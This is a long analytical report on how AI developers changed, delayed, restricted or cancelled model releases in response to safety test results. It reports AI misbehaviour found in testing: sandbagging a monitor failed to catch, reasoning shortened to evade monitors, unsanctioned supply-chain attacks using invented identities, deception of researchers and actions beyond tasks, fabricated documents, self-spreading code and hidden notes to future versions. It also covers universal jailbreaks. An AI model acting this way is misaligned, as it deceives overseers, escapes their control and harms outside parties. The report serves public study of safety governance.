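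The ASL-3 protections included classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content and can block them. Vetted users could get exemptions. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around the safeguards, and tightened its internal security.

This is strong evidence of instrumental use, because the rule existed in writing before the result and the company followed it. But Anthropic had not built the protections from scratch in response to a test. Seven months before the release, in October 2024, it published a plan that already described access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for responding to newly discovered ways around the safeguards. The plan is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

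The result therefore seems to have determined when these protections applied and to which model, and the expectation of such a result helps explain why they were ready. Anthropic calls this effect a *forcing function*, meaning pressure that gets difficult work done, and counts it among the policy's past successes. It also fits the experience of the American cities, which acted much more readily on evidence about things they already did. The case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have held Opus 4 back if the classifiers had not worked.

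### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that policy with version 3, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

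For some dangers the change is small. Anthropic still commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known chemical and biological weapons. The change is larger for AI systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such systems make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But its own plan includes experimental security research, logging all critical development activity and testing its models' behaviour, and it declines to guarantee the safety level of "AI this advanced".

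Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while its competitors continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

Its other argument is that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will reveal a danger or which safeguards will contain it. Two weeks before the rewrite, in a note on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This is a problem for the rule that worked with Opus 4, because if tests can no longer rule anything out, a rule triggered by doubt applies to every new model, dangerous or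 not.

The case against the change is that it leaves the hardest judgement until the pressure to release is greatest. Stelling and colleagues, whose study predates version 3, argue that vague and discretionary wording makes a company's decisions hard to predict and its promises hard to check. They also warn that if developers compare their risks with one another's, their standards could all fall together. Each developer could truthfully say that it was no worse than the rest. Anthropic partly addresses this. If a comparison with other companies' risks plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and the company must acknowledge any significant risk in absolute terms.

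How much the policy rewrite matters depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise. If it would have rewritten the policy anyway as soon as a pause became expensive, admitting this early was more honest and gave up little. If the embarrassment of breaking a public promise would have made it pause, or finish its safeguards in time, the rewrite removed a real constraint. The preparations for ASL-3 suggest that the promise did affect what the company worked on. They are weaker evidence that it would have paused, because a pause costs far more than a classifier.

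### A threshold crossed under the new policy

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to observe or expect AI progress at double the earlier rate, with AI's own contribution a plausible cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing's explanation that the judgement rested on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

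That determination was a forecast, so no single test score could have produced it. METR, an outside reviewer with access to extensive non-public data, had also read the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

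Crossing this threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy commits the company to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case for safety, while Anthropic's own protections are weaker. In a close race with a careless rival, neither condition applies. Anthropic remains free to delay anyway. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November the company postponed its latest model by six weeks to work on new protections. An overall judgement can therefore lead to caution, but such a decision depends on what the executives think at the time.

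### How far the rules bind

Companies can change the rules they write for themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployments and also propose changes to the rules for those decisions. The board decides whether to approve the changes after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give the public advance notice.

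Anthropic revised version 3 four times in its first five months. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the reviewers. Other changes weakened scrutiny. In July, the company stopped promising to show the fully unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show it to at least 200 employees.

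The July revision also changed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration, and that AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. This reasoning is coherent, but the change took effect a week before the date for which METR later judged a crossing plausible.

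An earlier revision came even closer to a release. On 14 May 2025, eight days before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument may be right, but Anthropic adopted it just before it had to meet the standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the analysis or the deadline prompted the change.

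Revisions near a release can also make a framework stricter. In August 2026, while assessing the first model it would rate Critical, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed to go beyond its current framework. It had already tightened monitoring during training, and it promised to add such safeguards to the framework.

How much a rule restrains a company can also depend on its exceptions. From October 2024, Anthropic required intensive attempts to break the ASL-3 safeguards before general release, but accepted access controls and monitoring for internal use and for sufficiently trusted customers. This exception makes sense for a vetted biology laboratory, but it also means the company can use a model internally before the safeguards for general release are ready.

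OpenAI explicitly allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and it must keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The case for this clause resembles Anthropic's argument that withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people once that ability is freely available. But the clause gives OpenAI a reason to look for evidence that its rivals are reckless, and its own leadership decides whether that evidence is good enough.

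### How outsiders graded the frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, of the organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how companies measure danger and what they measure it against, the median was 17%. A framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each of those criteria would have reached only 39%, the lowest such maximum of the four areas.

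Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so it is unclear whether a given test result crosses them. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause, and often did not make clear who had the final say or a veto.

These grades measure what companies wrote down, and a company might act more or less carefully than its framework requires. The grades also depend more on whether a company made a commitment than on how good the commitment is. They predate version 3 of Anthropic's framework and Google DeepMind's current one. They are useful mainly for showing how little the documents would help an outsider predict what a company would do with a bad result.

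A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Governance had the most room for improvement, with a score of 75% possible by combining the best practices and a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be easier to improve than risk analysis because other industries have worked out how to do it. A developer can name the person who decides, and give someone else the power to object, without waiting for better tests.

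## Which releases have been cancelled, delayed or restricted because of test results?

Developers held back models for safety reasons before any of them had a written framework. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is a precedent for restricting access but a poor example of a test result changing a plan, because OpenAI relied on its staff's judgement of how people might use the model and had no threshold to test it against.

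Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's first decision about this model was whether to give its own staff wide access to an early version. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage its internal systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company therefore set aside 24 hours, for the first time, to review the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) before granting that access. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February.

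The review lasted only a day. Anthropic later described a few problematic actions by early internal versions of the model, as well as problems in its safety processes that it found only after using the model internally. The model passed, so the review doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the model had failed.

The second decision, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was not to make the model generally available to customers. In testing, the model could find and exploit *zero-day vulnerabilities* in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. The same ability can help defenders fix flaws or help attackers break in. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on terms limiting them to cybersecurity work, so that defenders could start before attackers.

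Anthropic said in a footnote that its framework did not require this restriction. The company had assessed four dangers under the framework: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated AI research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it expected the risk to stay low even if everyone could use the model, though with substantial uncertainty. None of the four assessments covered cyberattacks by customers, the danger that led Anthropic to restrict the model. If Anthropic's executives had been less cautious, the framework would not have stopped them from selling the model to everyone.

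This case belongs on the second step of the four-step scale of evidence, where the evidence is the developer's own statement. Anthropic named a specific finding as a reason for a specific restriction that cost it sales. However, there is no public record of an earlier plan for general release, and Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to the model's cyber abilities, so it may have had other reasons.

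Critics suggested two other reasons why Anthropic restricted the model. The first was cost, since a very large model is expensive to run and a company short of computing power might prefer to serve a few dozen organisations. The second was publicity, since a model too dangerous to sell attracts attention, as GPT-2 did. Cost doesn't explain well why partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, because a company that only wanted to save computing power could have raised the price or limited the number of users. The publicity explanation is harder to test, since Anthropic could have welcomed the attention and still been worried about the model. Either motive may have contributed, but the cyber results better explain the form of the restriction.

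In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, and its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). One would expect this release if the missing safeguards had been the obstacle, but also if the model had become cheaper to run, so it doesn't settle the argument with the critics. In effect, the April results delayed general access by about two months and changed what the public got.

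### GPT-6 Astra: the delays

OpenAI had two reasons to slow GPT-6 Astra, and they arrived within weeks of each other.

OpenAI delayed some training after an accident during an evaluation. It was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents must exploit flaws in software, when some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not among them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems, expanded monitoring and strengthened alignment training. It resumed smaller-scale work after the pause, but held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

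OpenAI made these pauses and changed its routines because of what happened while it was running the test, not because of a test score. That makes the pauses a rather drastic example of process use.

The second reason was a test result. On 7 August OpenAI announced that after internal evaluations it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Stronger protections had also been applied to Claude Opus 4 a year earlier without confirmation that the model needed them. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading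 developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal

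Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

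### What OpenAI changed before releasing it

OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people defending computer systems.

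OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests. It refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with a cyberattack, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop work that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may then review the action and continue, but a task run through the developer interface ends. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

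Internally, OpenAI encrypted the model's saved versions and required Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them widely. It then limited access for an initial period.

Of the three cases, the evidence that test results changed a developer's decisions is strongest for OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for a Critical model, the company announced the finding and its consequences four weeks before the release, and its later reports describe the changes. The Hugging Face incident could also explain the changes, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company introduced strict controls on training and testing after the incident, then strengthened them further once it determined that Astra might be Critical.

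The evidence on the release date is weaker. OpenAI had not announced a date before August, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay lasted. The only evidence for the delay is OpenAI's own statement, supported by the White House official's remark.

### The bad results that did not stop it

OpenAI could use limits and filters to address the danger indicated by Astra's cyber rating. The problems found in other tests were harder to address this way, and OpenAI released the model with them.

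The first was a fall in *monitorability*, which is how well a model's written reasoning lets an overseer detect misbehaviour. OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read this reasoning, known as the chain of thought. Astra tended to write less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often left out the evidence a monitor needed. It was also much better at controlling what it wrote. OpenAI gave both models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In passages of around 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model that can control its reasoning in this way may also be able to write reasoning that hides what it is doing.

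OpenAI told Sol and Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this unprompted, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This weakens other evaluations too, because a model that can fail on purpose unnoticed can make its dangerous abilities seem weaker than they are.

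More reassuringly, Astra could not conceal long chains of reasoning inside innocent text. In tests of hidden sabotage, a sensitive monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning almost always caught it. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide. In one exception, OpenAI instructed it to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without telling it to hide. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none.

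OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline among the seven most important facts about the launch. OpenAI justified releasing Astra anyway by arguing that the model behaved better than its predecessor, so there should be less misbehaviour to catch.

Most, but not all, of the evidence on behaviour was favourable. Before Astra's release, AISI had tested whether it would attack outsiders while working on a cybersecurity task. AISI published its findings on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The table shows AISI's main comparison alongside those from the system card.

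| What the model did in the test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a second model that had blocked its command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
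| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an attack on an outside software project | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better than Sol in the first five tests, usually by a wide margin, but in AISI's test it was more than four times as likely as Sol to do the wrong thing. The safeguards that customers' requests pass through don't explain the contrast, because OpenAI and AISI both ran their tests without them.

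### Two sets of figures from AISI

AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it touched no real systems. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a typical run, in which Astra chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to submit the code for review. Astra sometimes made harmless contributions first to win trust, and sometimes disputed accurate security reviews.

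OpenAI had already reported results from AISI's testing on 3 September, and they look much milder than the ones AISI published later.

| Published | Instructions and scenarios | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| System card, 3 September | No mention of whether the internet was off limits | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| System card, 3 September | Internet access more explicitly disallowed | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
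| AISI, 28 September | Main comparison between models | 29.2% |
| AISI, 28 September | The ten scenarios most likely to trigger attacks | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| AISI, 28 September | The same ten, with anything not listed declared out of scope | 4 of 49 (8%) |

The 12% and 29.2% figures cannot come from the same measurement. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the system card came out, so the later figure most likely comes from new runs. AISI may also have changed the mix of scenarios or what it counted as an attack. The higher figure doesn't mean that Astra got worse between the two dates.

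In both sets of figures, clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks but did not eliminate them. This is only partly reassuring, because people who give an AI agent a task rarely list everything it must not do.

More importantly, the system card gave no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. A reader on 3 September could learn that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders, but not that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it was supposed to improve on. AISI may not have finished the comparison by then. If it had, OpenAI left out the strongest figure against its claim that Astra was better aligned.

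### Why the tests disagreed

One possible reason is that Astra had learned to avoid some kinds of misbehaviour but not others. OpenAI designed its planted-target test after the Hugging Face incident, and its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. In AISI's scenario, by contrast, the targets were outside projects that accept contributions from strangers. OpenAI says that it did not build training tasks to match the planted-target test, and that it created the first two tests in the table after Astra's training finished. Astra had therefore not simply memorised the right answers, but its good behaviour could carry over to some new situations and not others.

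Another possibility is that Astra detected that it was being tested. Apollo Research found that half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting mentioned being tested. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Awareness of testing could distort the results in either direction. A model might behave well in OpenAI's tests because it expects to be graded, or attack simulated projects because it thinks nothing is real and sees no harm in it. In AISI's test, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes spotted actual mistakes in the simulation. AISI acknowledged that if Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the findings are notably weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But it added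 that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated and then attacked real targets.

OpenAI tried to check for this problem by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI removed the cases in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check is limited because it relies on a model's reasoning to show whether the model knew it was being tested, and Astra's reasoning leaves out more than Sol's did.

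OpenAI's overall argument has the same weakness. The company accepted worse monitoring because its alignment tests looked good, but worse monitoring makes those tests harder to trust. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of the tests' limitations, noting that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The case for Astra was still reasonable, since most of the evidence favoured it over a model already in public use, but it was less secure than the claim that Astra was "better aligned" suggested.

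### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day AISI published its findings, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

Most of what is known about the reasons comes from the press. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in similar areas, so the new model seems to have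 lost some of that improvement.

OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, so outsiders can't see how often the model deceived anyone, how serious its unauthorised actions were, or what results OpenAI required for release. OpenAI normally reports such results in a system card at release, and this model was not released. The change log of the GPT-6 Astra system card lists new appendices in late September for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for a set of always-on agents called dots, but none for GPT-6.1 Astra. A cancelled model arguably poses less danger to the public than a released one, but its results would be more useful than most because they would show what scores led OpenAI to cancel a release.

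News outlets disagreed about whether the release of GPT-6.1 Astra had been cancelled or delayed. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) and *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) treated the decision as final, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) described a delay. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, so it was cancelled. "Delayed" is still a fair description of what customers experienced, because they had to wait for their upgrade until November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

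The case falls between the first and second steps of the scale. OpenAI gave safety as the reason, and the statement is credible because it was embarrassing to make. Unlike the other two cases, this one has evidence of an earlier plan, a launch in October, although that comes from journalists and not from a company document. We know that test results stopped the release, but not which ones or how bad they were.

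### Why did bad results stop one model and not the other?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its lower monitorability and the results of AISI's simulated attacks. Less than four weeks later, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and unauthorised actions. OpenAI has not explained why it treated the two models differently, but some explanations can be tested against the two cases.

**The new model may have been worse than the one it would replace.** OpenAI publicly argued for GPT-6 Astra largely on the grounds that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra, the same reasoning would count against it, so a single rule could explain both decisions. That rule would have to allow some declines, because GPT-6 Astra did worse than Sol on monitorability and on AISI's test. It might, for example, require only that behaviour not get worse overall on OpenAI's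 own tests. However, the phrase "meet the bar" suggests a fixed standard more than a comparison, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which it was without scores.

GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in more than half of OpenAI's tests, so a model could attack the target much less often, satisfy a comparative rule, and still be dangerous.

**Deception is harder to contain than a dangerous ability.** A company can limit a dangerous ability by restricting who may use it and filtering requests. A tendency to deceive is much harder to filter out because it can appear in any task. OpenAI calls alignment its main protection against harm from misbehaviour in wide public use and writes, "There is no substitute for this." It had particular reason to hold to that view after GPT-6 Astra, because it had accepted weaker monitoring on the ground that the model behaved well. It could not make that argument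 for GPT-6.1 Astra if the new model was as hard to monitor and behaved worse. OpenAI has not given this reason, and how easily GPT-6.1 Astra can be monitored is not public, but the reason follows from what the company wrote three weeks earlier.

**The summer's incidents had made OpenAI more cautious.** AI systems had attacked real targets during tests run by several organisations. The AI Security Institute described the behaviour in its own incident as "possible, sustained, and new". After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could hardly treat unauthorised actions as theoretical. But these events came before both decisions, so they can't by themselves explain why the outcomes differed. Their effect may have been gradual. OpenAI was still developing its new alignment tests while it prepared GPT-6 Astra, and updated some of them again on 22 September, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have faced stricter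 tests. The incidents probably do more to explain why OpenAI was looking so closely for this kind of behaviour than why one model failed.

**Political pressure that week may have affected how OpenAI announced the cancellation, but it does not explain why the company cancelled this product and not others.** The Associated Press reported the decision in the context of pressure on the industry and a wider push by AI companies to slow the development of autonomous systems. The US government had also been working since the summer on a process for evaluating models before release. Cancelling a model would have looked responsible, and OpenAI did so on the same day as AISI's unwelcome report. But the timing doesn't show that pressure caused the decision, because OpenAI had planned to launch in October and had to decide at around that time anyway. It also continued to release other products. It had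 released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, and on 29 September it added the always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, to its system card.

**GPT-6.1 Astra was easy to drop.** GPT-6 Astra was the first of a new generation, and OpenAI had already spent weeks strengthening its safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra was an interim upgrade to a model that customers had only just received. An online critique, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, stated that GPT-6.1 could be "trained largely within a week". If that is even roughly right, OpenAI lost little by starting again, although it gave up a model that it expected to be a major improvement and had to tell the public why.

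The low cost of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra helps explain why OpenAI acted on the test results, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since OpenAI would have released the model if the results had been good. Most plausibly, the model behaved worse in a way that OpenAI could not fix with filters, at a time when it was easy to replace. The case is good evidence that test results can lead a developer to cancel an upgrade, but much weaker evidence about whether similar results would have led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6 Astra, which would have cost the company far more.

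### GPT-6.2 Astra

The replacement arrived in November and still posed a cyber danger. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested both models and GPT-5.6 Sol against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. AISI published the report on 1 December and announced in an accompanying post that both Astra models had solved the network, its hardest to date.

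AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured their capabilities rather than what a customer could get the models to do. The result suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra needed safeguards and access limits at least as much as GPT-6 Astra had.

OpenAI had also promised in September not to accept further declines in monitorability "beyond a limit" in models after GPT-6 Astra unless it found new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit in the GPT-6 Astra system card, so outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra came to it.

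## What do outside testers' findings change?

When Anthropic and OpenAI restricted, delayed or cancelled models in 2026, they acted mainly on their own tests. Outside testers also find serious problems, but developers usually respond by fixing a safeguard, reporting more candidly or testing more safely, and still release the model.

### Ways past the safeguards

The best-documented repairs followed tests by AISI and CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work on 12 September 2025. The testers mostly looked for *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests.

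The fastest repair involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in the product in July 2025. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

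AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. From May 2025, AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI let AISI read its monitors' reasoning and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that AISI could find weaknesses faster than a criminal could. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) records seven universal jailbreaks from four rounds of testing. OpenAI had patched all seven by the agent's launch on 17 July, but had not yet given AISI the updated system for further testing.

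The collaboration continued through the launch of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to enforce its rules better or retrain the classifiers. By OpenAI's account, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and triggered many warnings that would probably have got a real attacker banned.

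Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of the classifiers that protect its models. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several kinds of weakness that the two institutes found, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a more general weakness, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that single attack. The company doesn't say how long any of the repairs took.

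The developers' later reports are less reassuring about whether the repairs hold. The table includes two OpenAI models from 2026.

| Model | Tester | What the tester found | What the developer did | Did the tester check the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Two security flaws | Fixed them within one business day | OpenAI reports no retest |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | AISI | Seven universal jailbreaks | Patched all seven by launch | Between rounds, but the updated system was still to be tested |
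| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | AISI and CAISI | Several ways past the classifiers | Patched some and redesigned the safeguards after one | Testers kept getting updated versions, but Anthropic gives no result for each repair |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, after six hours' work | Updated the safeguards several times | No, because of a configuration fault in the version AISI received |
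| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | AISI | Universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round | Worked to reproduce and block the reported ones by launch | In repeated rounds, and AISI expected to find more |

These are good examples of instrumental use, because each company links specific findings to specific repairs. But most of the information comes from the companies themselves. UK AISI and NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, welcomed the 2025 accounts but referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

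AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that after OpenAI fixed the weaknesses its testers had found, it was unclear how hard it would be to find new ones. A list of fixed weaknesses shows only that the old attacks no longer work. If testers try again and fail to break the system, or take ten times as long, they have measured an improvement.

A developer can try those old attacks on its next model. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-6 Astra, checking that it resisted jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

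### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what its developers want. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived people strategically more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the snapshot fabricated legal documents, tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for future versions of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it to customers or inside the company.

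Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card on 22 May 2025, the day it released Opus 4. The released model was a later version than the one Apollo tested. Anthropic explained that the early snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The company had not yet dealt with this problem when Apollo ran its tests, and in most of them Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic thought this explained most, but not all, of Apollo's results, and called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

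When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It relied on its own tests of similar situations, which led it to believe that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

Apollo Research did test the released model, but published its comparison with the early version four weeks after the launch, in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025). When Apollo gave the model a goal without stressing it, or gave it no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When Apollo told the model that only its goal mattered, the released version schemed less in four of the seven tasks and more in the other three, with no significant change overall.

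These results only partly support Anthropic's belief about the final model. The improvement came in the setting closer to ordinary use. But the problem Anthropic had identified, obedience to extreme instructions, should have shown up most clearly in the other setting, where little changed.

Anthropic didn't release the version that Apollo had advised against, so it didn't quite overrule its tester, as people sometimes say. But Apollo's findings may not have changed the product either, because Anthropic's own staff had already seen much the same behaviour and might have made the same changes without Apollo. Apollo's work did put an unwelcome finding into a public document. Anthropic launched the final version without waiting for Apollo to check it.

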